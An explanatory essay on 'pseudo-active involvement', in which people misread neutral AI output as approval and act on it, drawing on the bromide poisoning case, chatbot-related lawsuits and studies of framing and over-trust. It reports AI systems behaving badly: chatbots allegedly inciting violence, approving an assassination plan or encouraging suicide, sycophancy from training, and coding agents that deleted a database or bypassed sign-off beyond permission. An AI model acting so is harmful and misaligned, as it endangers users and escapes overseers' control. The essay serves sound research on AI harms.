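# Pseudo-active involvement: when people misread an AI's output as validation and act on it with catastrophic results

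## What this kind of risk is

Pseudo-active involvement is a kind of AI risk in which a person misreads a system's answer as confirmation that a belief is true or a plan is sound, then acts on it and does damage. The system takes no harmful step itself. Much of the discussion of AI danger concerns systems that act on their own or people who deliberately misuse them. Here, the person may mean well, and the answer may look harmless to anyone else who sees it. The term is not established, and this is a working definition.

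Most of the examples involve chatbots, but the definition covers any AI output, such as a paragraph of text, a credit score, a radar alert or a recommended dose. In each case, events follow a chain of six steps.

1. Question: a person asks the system something or sets it a task, usually with some assumptions built in.
2. Output: the system produces its text, score, alert or recommendation.
3. Reading: the person takes the output to mean something, which can differ from what it says.
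4. Belief: the person becomes convinced, or more convinced, that a claim is true or a plan is sound.
5. Act: the person does something because of that belief.
6. Harm: the act injures the person or somebody else.

In pseudo-active involvement, a person feels that an AI's output has validated a belief or plan when it has not. Errors can also come from a badly worded question, which can draw a correct answer to the wrong problem, or from an output that is false. Considering the question, the output and the person's reading of it separately makes it possible to identify which error occurred.

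### The bromide case

In August 2025, *Annals of Internal Medicine: Clinical Cases* published *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025). The paper gives the example of a 60-year-old man with no psychiatric or medical history who came to an emergency department afraid that his neighbour was poisoning him.

He had been reading about the harmful effects of table salt (sodium chloride) and was surprised that everything he found was about cutting down on sodium. He had studied nutrition in college, and he decided to experiment on himself by eliminating chloride instead. He consulted ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, and read there that bromide can replace chloride. He then bought sodium bromide online and used it in place of table salt for three months.

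Bromide salts were once a common ingredient in over-the-counter remedies for insomnia and anxiety. Too much bromide causes bromism, a form of poisoning that has psychiatric, neurological and skin symptoms and may have contributed to as many as 8% of psychiatric admissions in the early twentieth century. The man's bromide level was 1,700 milligrams per litre, while the top of the reference range is 7.3. Within a day of admission he was seeing and hearing things that were not there. He tried to escape, and the doctors placed him on an involuntary psychiatric hold. They treated him with intravenous fluids, electrolytes and an antipsychotic drug. He stayed in hospital for three weeks, recovered, and was still stable without medication two weeks after he left.

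The doctors never saw the patient's conversation with ChatGPT. From the timing, they inferred that he had used version 3.5 or 4.0, both long since superseded, and they concede that nobody will ever know for certain what answer he got. They also don't know his exact question, only that he was considering how to remove chloride from his diet. When they asked ChatGPT 3.5 what chloride can be replaced with, the reply included bromide. It noted that context matters, but it contained no specific health warning and no question about why they wanted to know, which they presume a medical professional would have asked.

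The technology news site Futurism describes a similar result from reporters at 404 Media, who typed "what can chloride be replaced with?" and received sodium bromide as a suggestion, along with a request for more context and again no warning. *After using ChatGPT, man swaps his salt for sodium bromide* reports a better result from a newer free version, which a journalist asked how to replace chloride in a diet. The reply began with a question about which of three goals the user had in mind, the first being to reduce salt, but it still mentioned bromide. Both the model and the wording had changed, so it is unclear which made the difference. According to Live Science's *Diagnostic dilemma*, an OpenAI spokesperson said in 2025 that the company was working to train its products to prompt users to seek professional advice.

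None of these retests recovers the original answer, since a chatbot's replies vary and depend on what came earlier in the conversation. But they do make Eichenberger and colleagues' account more likely than the others. They write that the man had read of the swap "though likely for other purposes, such as cleaning". If they are right, he mistook a statement about chemistry or household products for one about food. His question may have contributed, if he left out that he meant to eat the substitute. The output may have contributed too, since it probably named a toxic substance without identifying it as toxic. But if the lost log contained a line recommending sodium bromide as a seasoning, then he misread nothing, the output itself was dangerous, and the case belongs in another category.

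The man had already turned against chloride when he consulted ChatGPT, so that idea did not come from its answer. The answer may have given him the narrower belief that bromide was an acceptable substitute, and with it the sense that his experiment could go ahead.

His doctors also faced a misleading output. The laboratory reported a chloride level of 126 millimoles per litre, well above the normal ceiling of 108, in a man who had spent three months avoiding chloride. The usual test gives falsely high chloride readings when the sample contains a lot of bromide. The doctors compared the figure with his other results, suspected that it was false, talked to the Poison Control Department and concluded that he had bromism. The misleading reading did no damage because they checked it against other evidence.

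### Active, passive and pseudo-active involvement

Involvement is active when the AI takes the harmful step or directs a person to take it. ChatGPT's involvement would have been active if it had told the man to put sodium bromide on his food. Involvement is passive when the AI is part of the events but its output did not shape the decision to act. ChatGPT's involvement would have been passive if the man had picked up the bromide idea on a web forum and used ChatGPT that month only to draft emails. Involvement is pseudo-active when a person thinks the output endorses an act that, on a fair reading, it does not endorse, and then carries out the act.

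A fair reading of an output is what an attentive reader would take from it with the question and the whole reply in view. If a chatbot calls a plan excellent, it has endorsed the plan, even if doing so was foolish. A user who then goes ahead has not misread it, so the definition excludes this case. A user does misread the chatbot if they take its agreement with one of their premises, or a compliment on their careful thinking, as approval of the plan. Over-trust, which means relying on a system more than its accuracy in the case at hand justifies, makes this mistake more likely.

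The evidence needed to apply the definitions is often missing. Whether an output shaped a decision depends on what the person would have done without it, which nobody can observe. We also need the output's exact words to tell whether it endorsed the act, and nobody has them in the bromide case. We can therefore say only that the bromide case is probably pseudo-active.

Existing ways of classifying AI incidents do not separate these cases from others. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), an analysis of 1,901 AI incidents, uses four levels of autonomy from the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation. The levels are based on who stood between the system's act and the people it harmed. The closest level to pseudo-active involvement is "human support", in which a person commits the harmful act using the system as a tool. That level covers both people who misread a chatbot's output and people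 who deliberately misuse a chatbot.

The coding rules would also spread pseudo-active cases across several levels. An operator who misreads an alert and acts on it counts as a "human in the loop", because a person approved or executed the step. Output that harms its recipient without review counts as "human-out-of-the-loop", because under the rules the person harmed is never the human in the loop. The bromide case could therefore be coded as having no human involved between the system's output and the harm, although the man bought the salt and ate it himself. None of the four levels records how the person interpreted the output.

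### How a chatbot produces an answer

A chatbot runs on a language model, a very large set of numbers that training adjusts until the model predicts text well. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* illustrates this with an unfinished sentence, "Instead of turning left, she turned ___." Early in training, the model's predictions are largely random. After millions of sentences, it gets good at picking likely continuations, such as "right", "around" or "back". It answers questions the same way, one word or part of a word at a time. The choice among plausible continuations is partly random, so the same question can get different answers.

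A model trained only to predict text will produce plausible text, which may not be useful, so developers train it further on human judgements. OpenAI's *What is ChatGPT?* calls this method reinforcement learning with human feedback. It uses demonstrations, in which people show the model what a good answer looks like, and comparisons, in which people say which of several answers they prefer. Training then makes the preferred kind of answer more likely. People sometimes prefer answers that are untrue, and one by-product of this training is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or praise the user more than the facts warrant.

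The wording of a question affects the answer because the question is part of the text that the model continues. "Is this treatment safe?" and "Is this treatment dangerous?" are about the same fact, but they make different answers likely. Each also suggests what answer the person expects, and a model trained on people's preferences may lean towards that answer.

In *This Treatment Works, Right?*, Yun, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measured the effect under conditions that should have kept it small. They gave eight language models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, summaries of clinical trials and asked matched pairs of questions about the treatments, one worded positively and one negatively. The summaries stayed the same within each pair, so the evidence gave no reason for the conclusion to change. Another model then judged whether each answer implied that the treatment raised the medical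 outcome, lowered it, left it the same or had an uncertain effect. Across the eight models, the two answers in a pair agreed 72.0% of the time, compared with 76.2% when the researchers asked the identical positive question twice.

The difference of about four percentage points is modest but very unlikely to be due to chance. More surprisingly, nearly a quarter of the pairs disagreed at baseline, when nothing had changed, so in a single exchange ordinary variation changed the conclusion much more often than wording did. Some of that disagreement may be mild, because "no difference" and "uncertain" counted as different conclusions, and the judging model will have made some mistakes.

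Inconsistency grew in longer conversations, for which Yun and colleagues wrote a four-turn script. The user asks how effective a treatment is, then mentions a friend's success and some glowing testimonials, then concludes that the treatment must be safe, and finally thanks the model for its advice and promises to follow its recommendation. The last turn assumes that the model recommended the treatment, whether or not it did, which is the central misreading in pseudo-active involvement.

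The problem extends beyond medicine. *FramingQA* (2026) tested nine open models, which anyone can download and run, on questions from law, medicine, finance and simulated robotics. The facts stayed the same, but the phrasing or a premise placed before the question favoured one answer. Models that scored well on each version separately could still give different answers between versions. High accuracy on a standard test therefore gives little assurance to a user who asks a leading question. That user sees only one answer, cannot tell whether different phrasing would have changed it, and may treat it as independent support even though the question helped produce it.

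### How large the known harms are

The known cases are mostly small, involving one user and perhaps a few people nearby. The bromide case harmed one man, who recovered. Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues (2025), psychiatrists at the University of California, San Francisco, report a single patient whose psychosis first appeared alongside chatbot use, and they caution that it remains unclear to what extent such cases are new illness or existing illness made worse. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) mentions reports that link long AI conversations to delusional beliefs and then to real-world harm, but describes empirical research so far as limited. It also puts ChatGPT's weekly users at more than 800 million. With that many users, even a very rare misreading would occur regularly, and case reports cannot show how rare it is.

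Pseudo-active involvement that causes a catastrophe, meaning many deaths or comparable damage, is so far an extrapolation from small cases. It supposes that someone misreads an AI's output in the same way while controlling something much more dangerous.

Most writing on AI catastrophe is about other risks. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) sorts hypothetical events that kill all or almost all humans by whether anyone intended to kill and, if so, whether it was states, institutions, individuals or the AI itself. A catastrophe that began with a misreading could be of either kind. An engineer who mistakes a cautious safety assessment for a clearance intends no deaths, but a commander who mistakes an ambiguous warning for proof of an attack and strikes first does. The taxonomy does not address what led to the intention, and none of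 its five scenarios depends on a person misreading an AI's output.

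## How it differs from AI that acts, incites or assists

In July 2025 a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a founder's production database, then reported that it had done so without permission. The same year Amazon's Kiro agent, assigned to fix a bug, bypassed a two-person sign-off and took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about thirteen hours. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) cites both as cases in which a system did something its user had not asked for or had forbidden. Neither incident depended on how anyone interpreted an output. If Replit's agent had only described the database as rarely used, and the founder had taken that as clearance to delete it, the loss would have been the same but the AI's involvement would have been pseudo-active.

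Conversations are harder to classify because a chatbot's reply can propose a harmful act, approve of one or help with one, or do none of these and still leave the user believing that it approved. Three questions help to separate these cases: who came up with the plan, whether the output, read fairly, endorsed the act, and whether it supplied means or only encouragement.

### Three tests

In some cases, it is enough to know who proposed the act. If the chatbot proposed it and the person carried it out, the AI directed the harm and its involvement was active. This test applies to the act itself, not to every idea that contributed to it. In the bromide case, ChatGPT probably named the substance, but the man seems to have decided on his own to eat it.

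The endorsement test separates most cases, and its result can depend on the user's question as much as on the AI's answer. *The Dark Side of AI Companionship* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asked Replika, a companion app that simulates friendship and romance, whether it was all right to hit a brother with a belt. Replika replied that it was fine with it, which amounts to approval of violence only because of the question. A reply that only expresses sympathy with a user's grievance does not endorse revenge.

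An AI that supplies the means for an act, such as information, materials or a worked-out plan, is assisting if the user has already stated a harmful purpose, however neutral its tone. A user who hides the purpose and collects facts is misusing a tool. That user hasn't misread the output as validation, because they never looked for approval. A case can still be pseudo-active involvement when the AI supplies something useful, since an innocent answer can contain a fact that the person then misapplies.

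| Who proposed the act? | Does the output approve, fairly read? | Does it supply means? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI | Yes | Either way | Active involvement, by incitement |
| The person | Yes | No | Genuine encouragement |
| The person | Either way | Yes, after the person disclosed a harmful purpose | Assistance |
| The person | No, and the person does not think so | Yes, with the purpose hidden | Misuse of a tool |
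| The person | No, but the person thinks so | No, or only incidentally | Pseudo-active involvement |

Genuine encouragement and assistance fit none of the three kinds of involvement defined earlier. They are not strictly active because the AI did not take or direct the harmful step, not passive because its output shaped the decision, and not pseudo-active because the person read that output correctly. A long conversation can move from one row of the table to another, so the tests work best on one act at a time.

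### Five cases

Several acts of violence have drawn attention because the people who committed them had been talking to a chatbot. Most of these cases fall partly or wholly outside the category of pseudo-active involvement.

Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old from Jupiter, Florida, began using Google's Gemini chatbot in August 2025 for writing, shopping and travel planning. He died by suicide in early October, and his father sued Google the following March. The Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit alleges Google chatbot was behind a user's delusions and death* reports the complaint's allegations that Gemini addressed him as a lover, convinced him that he had to free it from captivity and sent him on "missions". In late September he went to an area near Miami International Airport, carrying knives and wearing tactical gear, to intercept a truck and stage a "catastrophic accident". The truck never appeared,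 and he did not carry out the attack. The complaint also alleges that Gemini made Google's chief executive the target of another mission and later encouraged Gavalas to kill himself.

If those allegations are true, Gemini proposed the acts and its involvement was active. Gavalas also allegedly asked Gemini whether they were role-playing, and it answered no. The missions resemble science fiction, so a reader might think Gavalas mistook a game for reality, but such a denial would make that much harder to argue.

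Google disputes this account. In a statement reported in CBS News' *Google faces first lawsuit alleging its AI chatbot encouraged a Florida man*, the company said that it designed Gemini not to encourage real-world violence or suggest self-harm, but that its models are not perfect. It also said that Gemini "clarified that it was AI" and referred Gavalas to a crisis hotline many times. The complaint had already alleged that the behaviour "was not a malfunction" and resulted from a decision that Gemini should never break character.

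Google's answer is stronger for the suicide than for the trip to the airport. Repeated referrals to a hotline count against the claim that the conversation as a whole endorsed suicide, although their timing matters and later encouragement could override them. They matter little for the airport trip, because a chatbot can identify itself as AI and still give an instruction. A full log might change the conclusion about either act, for instance by showing that Gavalas wrote the missions and Gemini only continued them. MLex's *Google files reply in support of dismissing US case* (2026) reports that by July 2026 Google was asking a court to dismiss a suit over a Florida Gemini user's suicide, which appears to be this case.

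On Christmas Day 2021, Jaswant Singh Chail, then 19, entered the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow, intending to kill Queen Elizabeth II. He had exchanged thousands of messages with a Replika companion. When he told it that he believed his purpose was to assassinate the Queen, it replied, "That's very wise." Mr Justice Hilliard sentenced him to nine years in 2023 and said in his remarks that Chail had homicidal thoughts and had acted on them before he became psychotic.

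That finding points to Chail, not the chatbot, as the originator of the plan. But the chatbot's reply plainly approved of it, so the case is genuine encouragement and not pseudo-active involvement. Chail did not imagine the approval, though he was wrong to take it seriously, since a companion app's enthusiasm is automatic.

The case of Stein-Erik Soelberg may come closer. Soelberg killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, in Connecticut in 2025. Her heirs are suing OpenAI and its business partner Microsoft. According to O'Brien's (2026) summary in *Google Gemini was a deadly 'AI wife' for this 36-year-old*, the suit alleges that ChatGPT intensified Soelberg's "paranoid delusions" and helped direct them at his mother. OpenAI called the situation heartbreaking and said it would review the filings.

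This allegation is mainly about a belief, and agreeing that somebody is dangerous is different from agreeing that one should kill them. If ChatGPT confirmed Soelberg's suspicions and he took that as permission to kill, its involvement in the killing was pseudo-active, even though it did endorse the false belief behind it. If ChatGPT was the first to suggest that his mother was a threat, it also originated part of the reasoning, and the case moves closer to incitement. The allegation as O'Brien reports it does not establish that Soelberg thought ChatGPT approved of the killing, so it does not show that he misread ChatGPT.

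Florida's attorney general alleges that the suspect in the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, in which two people died, used ChatGPT in preparing the attack. OpenAI has responded that ChatGPT gave factual answers available from public sources and did not encourage violence. If both are right, the case is misuse of a tool, or assistance if the suspect's questions made the purpose plain. It would be pseudo-active involvement only if the suspect took the fact that ChatGPT answered as a sign of approval.

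The last case cannot be classified. In February 2026 Jesse Van Rootselaar, aged 18, killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. O'Brien reports that, according to OpenAI, the company's abuse detection identified her account in June 2025 for "furtherance of violent activities", the company considered alerting the police, and she got around a ban with a second account. These facts do not include what ChatGPT wrote, whether she was seeking approval or whether any reply affected her decision. The ban does not show how ChatGPT responded, because a company can close an account whether its chatbot encouraged the user or refused to continue.

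None of the five is a clean example, and the bromide case remains a better fit. That may partly reflect how such cases become known. A lawsuit is easier to bring when the chatbot's words look terrible, so the cases that reach court will tend to be those where it directed or encouraged the user, rather than those where somebody misread an innocuous answer.

### Where existing classifications put a misreading

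Zhang and colleagues' classification comes closest to the three tests. They collected 35,390 excerpts that 10,149 Replika users had posted on Reddit between 2017 and 2023, and sorted the AI's role in the harmful ones by who initiated the behaviour and how directly the AI took part. The AI is a "perpetrator" if it initiates and carries out the harm, for example by insulting the user, and an "instigator" if it initiates harmful behaviour and encourages the user to join in. When the user initiates the behaviour, the AI is a "facilitator" if it takes part or helps, and an "enabler" if it encourages the user or fails to discourage or correct them.

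A misreading would usually come under "enabler", since the user had the idea and the AI did not correct it. But that label also covers a reply in which Replika declared its love for the Nazi leader Heinrich Himmler after a user praised him. The category therefore combines open endorsement with failure to correct, and that difference matters here. The researchers also began by selecting harmful AI behaviour, so they would have left out a harmless reply that was misread by a user who had not disclosed a plan. The excerpts are screenshots that users chose to share, so they rarely show what anyone did afterwards.

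*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) offers a broader scheme, which combines 1,725 risks from 74 existing frameworks. A misreading fits most obviously under "overreliance and unsafe use", which includes trusting an AI inappropriately and coming to harm by using it in a critical situation. If the output encouraged the act, the case might belong under "exposure to toxic content", and if the output was untrue, under "false or misleading information", so classifying a case requires some judgement about what the output said. But over-reliance is much broader than misreading. It includes emotional dependence, for example, and a patient who follows a clearly stated but wrong dose has relied too much on the system without misreading it.

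Slattery and colleagues also classify each risk by its cause: a human, an AI, or "other", which includes risks that arise from the interaction between the two. About 21% of the risks they coded fell under "other". The AI Incident Database's *MIT* page applies the scheme to 988 actual incidents and lists the main cause as AI in 699, a human in 281 and "other" in only 8. The five most common risk domains account for 948 incidents, which leaves at most 40 for human-computer interaction and socioeconomic harm combined. These figures cannot show how often misreadings occur, because an automated process assigned the labels and the database's definition of "other" does not mention interaction. They do suggest that most misreadings in the database are attributed to either the AI or the user.

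Besides the levels of autonomy, which put misreadings in different categories, *Whose Risks Count?* codes harm by whether it first arose in the system's own output or behaviour, in people's use of the system, or in wider systems such as the labour market. Harm arising in use includes over-reliance, but also manipulation by the system and deliberate exploitation by a user. Another rule assigns deliberate use of AI to do harm to "malicious actors and misuse", and failures of the system itself to misinformation or malfunction. Somebody who misreads a reply and then attacks a neighbour fits neither description well, because they do harm deliberately but don't use the AI to do it. The rules also count harm alleged in a lawsuit as reported, so a coder working from the Gavalas complaint would record the family's version.

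Critch and Tsimerman's taxonomy sorts disasters by intent. A disaster that began with a mistaken all-clear is unintentional, while one that began when somebody mistook an output for approval of a planned killing falls under individual intent, even if the killer meant only some of the victims to die. The AI's contribution could be identical in both.

To count misreadings, a database would need to record both the output and what the person took it to mean. Current repositories are a poor source for this. Wang and colleagues, who built their own classification from 695 incidents, observe that the interaction between person and system is among the least consistently recorded parts of an entry.

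### How disputable a fair reading is

The category depends on what counts as a fair reading, and people can disagree about that. In the Gavalas case, the family emphasises instructions and Google emphasises disclaimers. A critic could also argue that if training leads a model to please its users, a user who detects approval in its tone may be reading it correctly. Excluding those users, and everyone who received approval in plain words, might leave only ordinary human error, which hardly needs its own category.

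Researchers could measure whether readers agree on what an output meant. They could give several people the complete exchange, without revealing what the user did next, and ask whether the output approves of the act. If nearly all of them say it doesn't, and there is good evidence that the user thought it did, the involvement is pseudo-active. If the readers are split, the output was ambiguous and the case should not be counted. Readers should not know the outcome, because people who know that somebody died may see approval in words they would otherwise have found neutral.

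Existing studies give some reason to think this could work, although none measured endorsement. In Zhang and colleagues' study, two researchers independently coded 400 posts and reached a Cohen's kappa above 0.67 for every category of harm, but only after revising their definitions together. Kappa measures agreement, with 0 meaning no better than chance and 1 meaning perfect. In *Whose Risks Count?*, two AI models coded the same sample of incidents in three separate runs, with kappas of 0.88 to 0.90 for the type of risk but only 0.73 to 0.80 for where the harm arose. The lower figures are more relevant, since deciding whether an output or its reader was at fault is a judgement about where the harm arose. They may also be too high, because both models were versions of Anthropic's Claude and could share the same habits of interpretation.

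The critic is right that tone is part of an output and that gushing over a plan amounts to approving it. The remaining cases still differ slightly from ordinary error, because a chatbot's answer, unlike a reference book's entry, can vary with the wording of the question.

The distinction also affects how harm can be prevented where the border is blurred. A developer can train a chatbot to stop approving of violent plans, but even removing every real endorsement would not stop the harm that occurs when people mistake neutral or cautious answers for approval. Preventing that harm would require the chatbot to state plainly what its answers do not cover, and users to check their understanding before they act.

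## How an answer comes to be read as an endorsement

People can misread an AI's answer as an endorsement even when the answer is true and neutral. This is a separate problem from wrong or flattering answers, which can harm people who understand them correctly.

### Stated, implied and inferred meaning

Suppose a lorry driver asks whether a bridge is open and gets the reply "It's open to cars." The reply mentions only cars, but it implies that the bridge is closed to lorries, because a helpful person who knew that lorries could cross would have said so. The philosopher Paul Grice explained such implied meanings by the assumption people share in conversation that the other person is trying to cooperate. If the driver then decides that an empty lorry is light enough to cross, the driver has made an inference that nothing in the reply supports.

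An answer endorses a plan if it states or implies that the plan is sound, as a plain "yes" to "Is this safe?" does. Pseudo-active involvement begins when the user infers an endorsement that the answer neither states nor implies.

### Five kinds of misreading

The exchanges below are invented, and a real conversation could involve several of these mistakes at once.

Sometimes a person takes the answer to one question as the answer to another. A man whose heating has failed asks a chatbot whether charcoal makes less smoke than wood. It correctly replies that charcoal makes much less, and he carries a lit barbecue into his bedroom. He wanted to know whether the air would be safe to breathe, but he asked only about smoke, and burning charcoal gives off carbon monoxide, which is invisible and has no smell. The bromide case follows the same pattern, if the doctors reconstructed it correctly.

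A user can also take fiction or role-play as fact. A woman writing a thriller asks a chatbot to play a retired spy. A week later, in the same conversation, she asks the spy about a van outside her real house, and the character replies that it looks like a surveillance team. She takes this continuation of the story as fact and confronts the driver. A fair reading of the reply is harder to determine here, because she moved from the novel to her own life without saying so. If she had asked whether the spy was serious and the chatbot had said yes, the fault would lie mostly with the output.

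The third mistake is to read "this could work" as "this will work". A man asks whether a timber prop could hold up his sagging balcony during a party. The chatbot replies that it could, depending on the load and the ground beneath the prop. He installs one without checking either and invites thirty people.

People may also take the lack of an objection as approval. An office worker pastes in a letter accusing a colleague of theft and asks for help with the tone. The chatbot makes the letter more polite, and the worker sends it, assuming the chatbot would have objected if the accusation were unfair. A friend might well have objected, but the worker asked the chatbot only about tone, and it had no information about the accusation beyond the letter.

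Finally, a user can take the model for an independent expert when it is repeating the user's own premises. A woman tells a chatbot that her rash began when she started drinking from a new well and that a nearby factory dumps solvents. When she asks for a summary, the chatbot writes that the timing of her symptoms is consistent with solvent exposure. She tells her neighbours that an AI has traced her illness to the factory. The neighbours take this as independent confirmation of her account, but the chatbot had no other evidence.

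### Whether a chatbot can endorse anything

On one view, a chatbot can't endorse a plan, because endorsement takes an opinion about the plan and a willingness to answer for it later, and a system that predicts text has neither. Osler (2025), in *Hallucinating with AI*, describes a related position in which some philosophers compare chatbots to people who talk without caring whether what they say is true. If that first view is right, everyone who finds approval in a chatbot's output has misread it, including a user whom it explicitly told to go ahead.

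The opposite view is that endorsement depends on the words and their setting. An automatic sign that reads "Safe to cross" means that drivers can cross, even though nobody thinks the sign has an opinion. A parrot could say "Your plan is safe" without endorsing anything, because nobody offers parrots as advisers. Companies do offer chatbots to the public as a source of answers, so the same words have their usual meaning in a chatbot's reply.

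The second view suits the definition of pseudo-active involvement better. If no output could endorse an act, the category would include cases where a chatbot openly praised a killing, and the user would get all the blame for believing the praise. But the first view has some force for implied meaning. Grice's explanation requires a speaker who is trying to help and would have spoken up, and a chatbot that is correcting a letter may produce none of the warnings a friend would give. A reader can therefore fairly consider what a chatbot's words state and ordinarily imply, but should infer very little from the absence of a warning that nobody asked for.

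### How readers judge confidence

Chatbots rarely display how likely an answer is to be right, so readers estimate it from the prose. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared those estimates with the probability that the model assigned to its answer. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and a small version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions. Across the main experiments, 301 people each read answers to 40 questions and estimated the chance that each answer was correct.

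The researchers measured calibration by sorting the estimates into bands and comparing the average confidence in each band with the share of answers that were right. If readers are 90% confident in a set of answers and only 60% are correct, the error for that band is 30 percentage points. They also measured discrimination, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher estimate than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect discrimination scores 1.

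Readers did much worse than the models on both calibration and discrimination. The models' own confidence scored between 0.75 and 0.78 on discrimination, while people who read the standard explanations scored about 0.59 or 0.60. On the multiple-choice questions, readers' calibration errors came mainly from overestimating the models' accuracy.

Some of that overconfidence may come from the choice of questions. Steyvers and colleagues picked questions on which the models' confidence varied widely, and the models got only 50% to 63% of them right, so readers used to better answers would have overestimated their accuracy. The choice of questions doesn't explain why readers could hardly tell right answers from wrong ones. The models are also old, and newer ones make fewer mistakes, but those mistakes aren't necessarily easier to notice.

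Longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers but no better at judging which were correct. In a second experiment, the researchers varied how long the explanations were and how sure they sounded. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34, while the briefest replies gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am not sure". Readers trusted long explanations more than short ones, and short ones more than bare answers. But their discrimination, or ability to tell correct answers from incorrect ones, was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with bare answers, and the analysis favoured no real difference between the two. The length of an answer therefore does not imply that the model knows the subject, though readers may take it as a sign that it does.

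Mild qualifications can also have little effect. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on answers that opened with "It's most likely" 84% of the time, the same rate as for answers that opened with "I am sure". For answers that opened with "I'm not completely sure, maybe it's", the rate was zero. Because people could only choose whether or not to rely on an answer, some may have understood that "most likely" leaves room for error and accepted the risk. Accepting that risk is reasonable in a quiz, but it would be unreasonable if the answer determined whether thirty guests stood on a balcony.

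### Where medical advice gets lost

Most real conversations start with a person deciding what to mention. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (February 2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues recruited 1,298 people in the UK and asked them to handle medical scenarios as if they were at home. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios and agreed on the right course of action for each, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain each scenario. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever method they would normally use, and collected 600 responses for each group.

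When the models received the full scenarios directly, they named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time. People using those models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose correctly in fewer than 44.2%. They were no better than the control group at choosing what to do and worse at naming a relevant condition, which the control group had 1.76 times the odds of doing.

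The transcripts help show where performance dropped. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations and found that 16 began with only part of the necessary information, though users added more later in seven of those. Some users also asked narrow questions such as "Could this be related to stress?", which limited what the model was likely to discuss. Across all the conversations in the study, the models mentioned a relevant condition 66% to 73% of the time, well below their rate without users.

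Users also left relevant conditions out of their final answers, naming one about half as often as the models had in conversation. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Users listed an average of 1.33, of which 38.7% were correct, so their choices were only slightly better than the full set of suggestions. One participant explained a decision by saying "the AI seemed pretty confident".

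This is good evidence that people can miss important parts of a chatbot's output. It is weaker evidence about endorsement, because someone who forgets a correct suggestion may not have thought the chatbot approved of staying at home. The partial first messages are closer to the charcoal example, since a model can give a sensible answer about the symptoms it receives and the user can apply that answer to different symptoms. The participants were also acting out illnesses, and the models date from 2024. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical tests but think it is unclear whether people using them would do better.

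### Osler's argument about social confirmation

These experiments treat a chatbot as a source of information. Osler, a philosopher at the University of Exeter, argues that people also experience it as a companion, and that this changes how its agreement affects them.

The argument starts from how people check reality with each other. Someone who hears a ringing noise asks a partner whether they hear it too, and someone who has quarrelled with a colleague tells a friend, partly to find out whether their version sounds right. A chatbot that remembers details and replies warmly can seem like someone to check with, even to users who know it isn't a person. Its agreement then makes a belief feel shared, and so more real, which writing the belief in a notebook would not do. Osler thinks the effect is stronger because the chatbot also seems as authoritative as a reference work.

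But a chatbot usually builds on whatever the user tells it. In Osler's example, a user asks Claude how to recover a large inheritance that they say their mother is hiding in a Swiss vault. Claude accepts the story as a difficult family situation and suggests talking to the mother, researching Swiss law and hiring a lawyer. The reply doesn't confirm that the inheritance exists, but a user could take it as confirmation, either because Claude raised no doubt or because it restated the story in a competent, professional tone. The letter-writer and the woman with the well made these same mistakes.

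Psychiatrists have long observed that people with delusions often don't act on them. Osler also suggests, more speculatively, that a chatbot's confirmation might help lead them to act by making a private belief seem part of a shared reality. The main example is Jaswant Singh Chail, but his case is a poor test of the argument. His chatbot approved of his plan outright, so we can't learn from it whether a chatbot would have the same effect by merely accepting a user's premises.

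A simpler explanation is that people may trust a chatbot's agreement because they think it knows a lot, not because they feel any companionship with it. In support of this, longer explanations made Steyvers and colleagues' participants more confident, although they had no relationship with the system. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But…*, also found that phrases such as "I'm not sure, but" changed how far people followed an AI search engine without changing how human it seemed.

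Neither result refutes Osler, because both studies used short factual tasks and the social effect should be strongest in long personal conversations. Osler also doesn't claim that users must believe the chatbot is human, and Kim and colleagues note that people can treat machines socially without realising it. A direct test would show people the same words of agreement in three forms, as a message from a companion chatbot, a search result and a printed page, then compare how sure they became and how willing they were to act. If the chatbot's message had no greater effect, that would weaken the social part of the argument.

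Even if Osler is right about the feeling, the feeling is not evidence for the belief. A partner's answer about the ringing noise is useful because the partner can listen for it too, whereas Claude has no access to the vault. A user who feels confirmed has mistaken their own account for a second opinion, and a friendly conversation may make that mistake easier.

### Changes to wording and display

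Kim and colleagues tested whether hedges make people rely less on wrong answers. They gave 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Some answered without AI, and the rest saw AI answers, half of which were wrong. For one group, half the AI answers opened with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". Another group saw impersonal hedges such as "It's not clear, but it seems".

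People who saw no hedges accepted 67% of the AI's wrong answers. First-person hedges lowered this to 52% and raised overall accuracy from 63.9% to 72.8%. Impersonal hedges had a smaller effect that was not statistically significant. People who had no AI were right 74.2% of the time, but this is weaker evidence against using AI than it sounds, because the system in the study was wrong half the time.

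The researchers placed the hedges at random, so a hedge did not indicate whether that answer was wrong. Part of the benefit probably came from people checking for themselves, since those in the first-person group reported searching the internet more often when an answer was hedged. Most participants who saw hedges thought the system had been unable to answer properly. A few thought it was avoiding liability or trying to seem human, and a user who sees a hedge that way has less reason to check. Microsoft now includes first-person hedges in its design guidance, but warns that measures against over-reliance can backfire and need testing with real users.

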